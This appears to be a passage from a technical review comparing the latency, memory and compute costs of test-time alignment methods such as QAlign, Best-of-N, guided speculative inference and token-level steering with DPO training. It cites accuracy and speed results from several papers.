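Operation counts don't measure how long a user waits. Best-of-N can write its candidates in parallel, but QAlign must finish one rewrite before it starts the next. With 1,024 steps and 500-token answers, it writes about 256,000 tokens in sequence. At 100 tokens per second, the user would wait about 43 minutes, compared with five seconds for one ordinary answer. An operator could run several shorter chains in parallel, but each would need some steps to move away from its starting answer.

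Search also needs memory for two models. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model and a reward model of the same size take 16 gigabytes each. A DPO model takes no more memory than the SFT model it replaces.

Choosing better places to cut can reduce the number of steps. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that random cuts waste much of the compute in Karan and Du's method, because at most positions one next token has nearly all the probability and the model would write the same thing again. Their sampler concentrates rewrites where the next token is less predictable. QAlign could use the same idea, but its acceptance rule would have to change, because the length ratio is correct only when every position is equally likely to be chosen.

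Another saving is to let a small model do most of the writing. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, combine this with Soft Best-of-N. For each step of a solution:

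1. The small model writes n versions of the step.
2. The large model calculates how probable it finds each version, and a reward model scores each one.
3. The method adjusts every score by the logarithm of the large model's probability divided by the small model's, and divides that logarithm by 20. A version that the large model finds 100 times less likely than the small one does loses 0.23, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.
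4. Soft Best-of-N picks a version using the adjusted scores.
5. If the chosen version scores below 0.5, the large model writes n versions itself and Soft Best-of-N picks one of those.

The adjustment lets the method aim for the large model's target distribution even though the small model writes the text. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model and n = 16, it completed 51% more steps per second than Soft Best-of-N on the large model alone, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Its solutions had slightly more steps, so total time fell by less than time per step, and by at most 28% in any setting. If compute also fell by 28%, Best-of-16 would use as much compute as DPO training after about 100,000 queries instead of 70,000.

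The reward model limits the saving because it took up much of the running time, and a smaller draft model doesn't make it faster. Geuter and colleagues tested only maths and science questions, with a reward model that grades each step of a solution, so the method's benefit for general instructions is unknown.

Some methods steer a single answer token by token instead of generating multiple candidates. If steering takes one extra pass by a model of the same size, it would use as much compute as DPO training only after about 2.2 million queries. *LLMdoctor* (2026) compares several such methods with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, counting a tie as half a win. ARGS won 26% of its comparisons with DPO, the newer GenARM won 52%, and LLMdoctor's own method won 61%. GPT-4o was the judge, so a rule-checked test such as IFEval is still needed to show whether a single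 steered answer follows instructions as well as DPO's.
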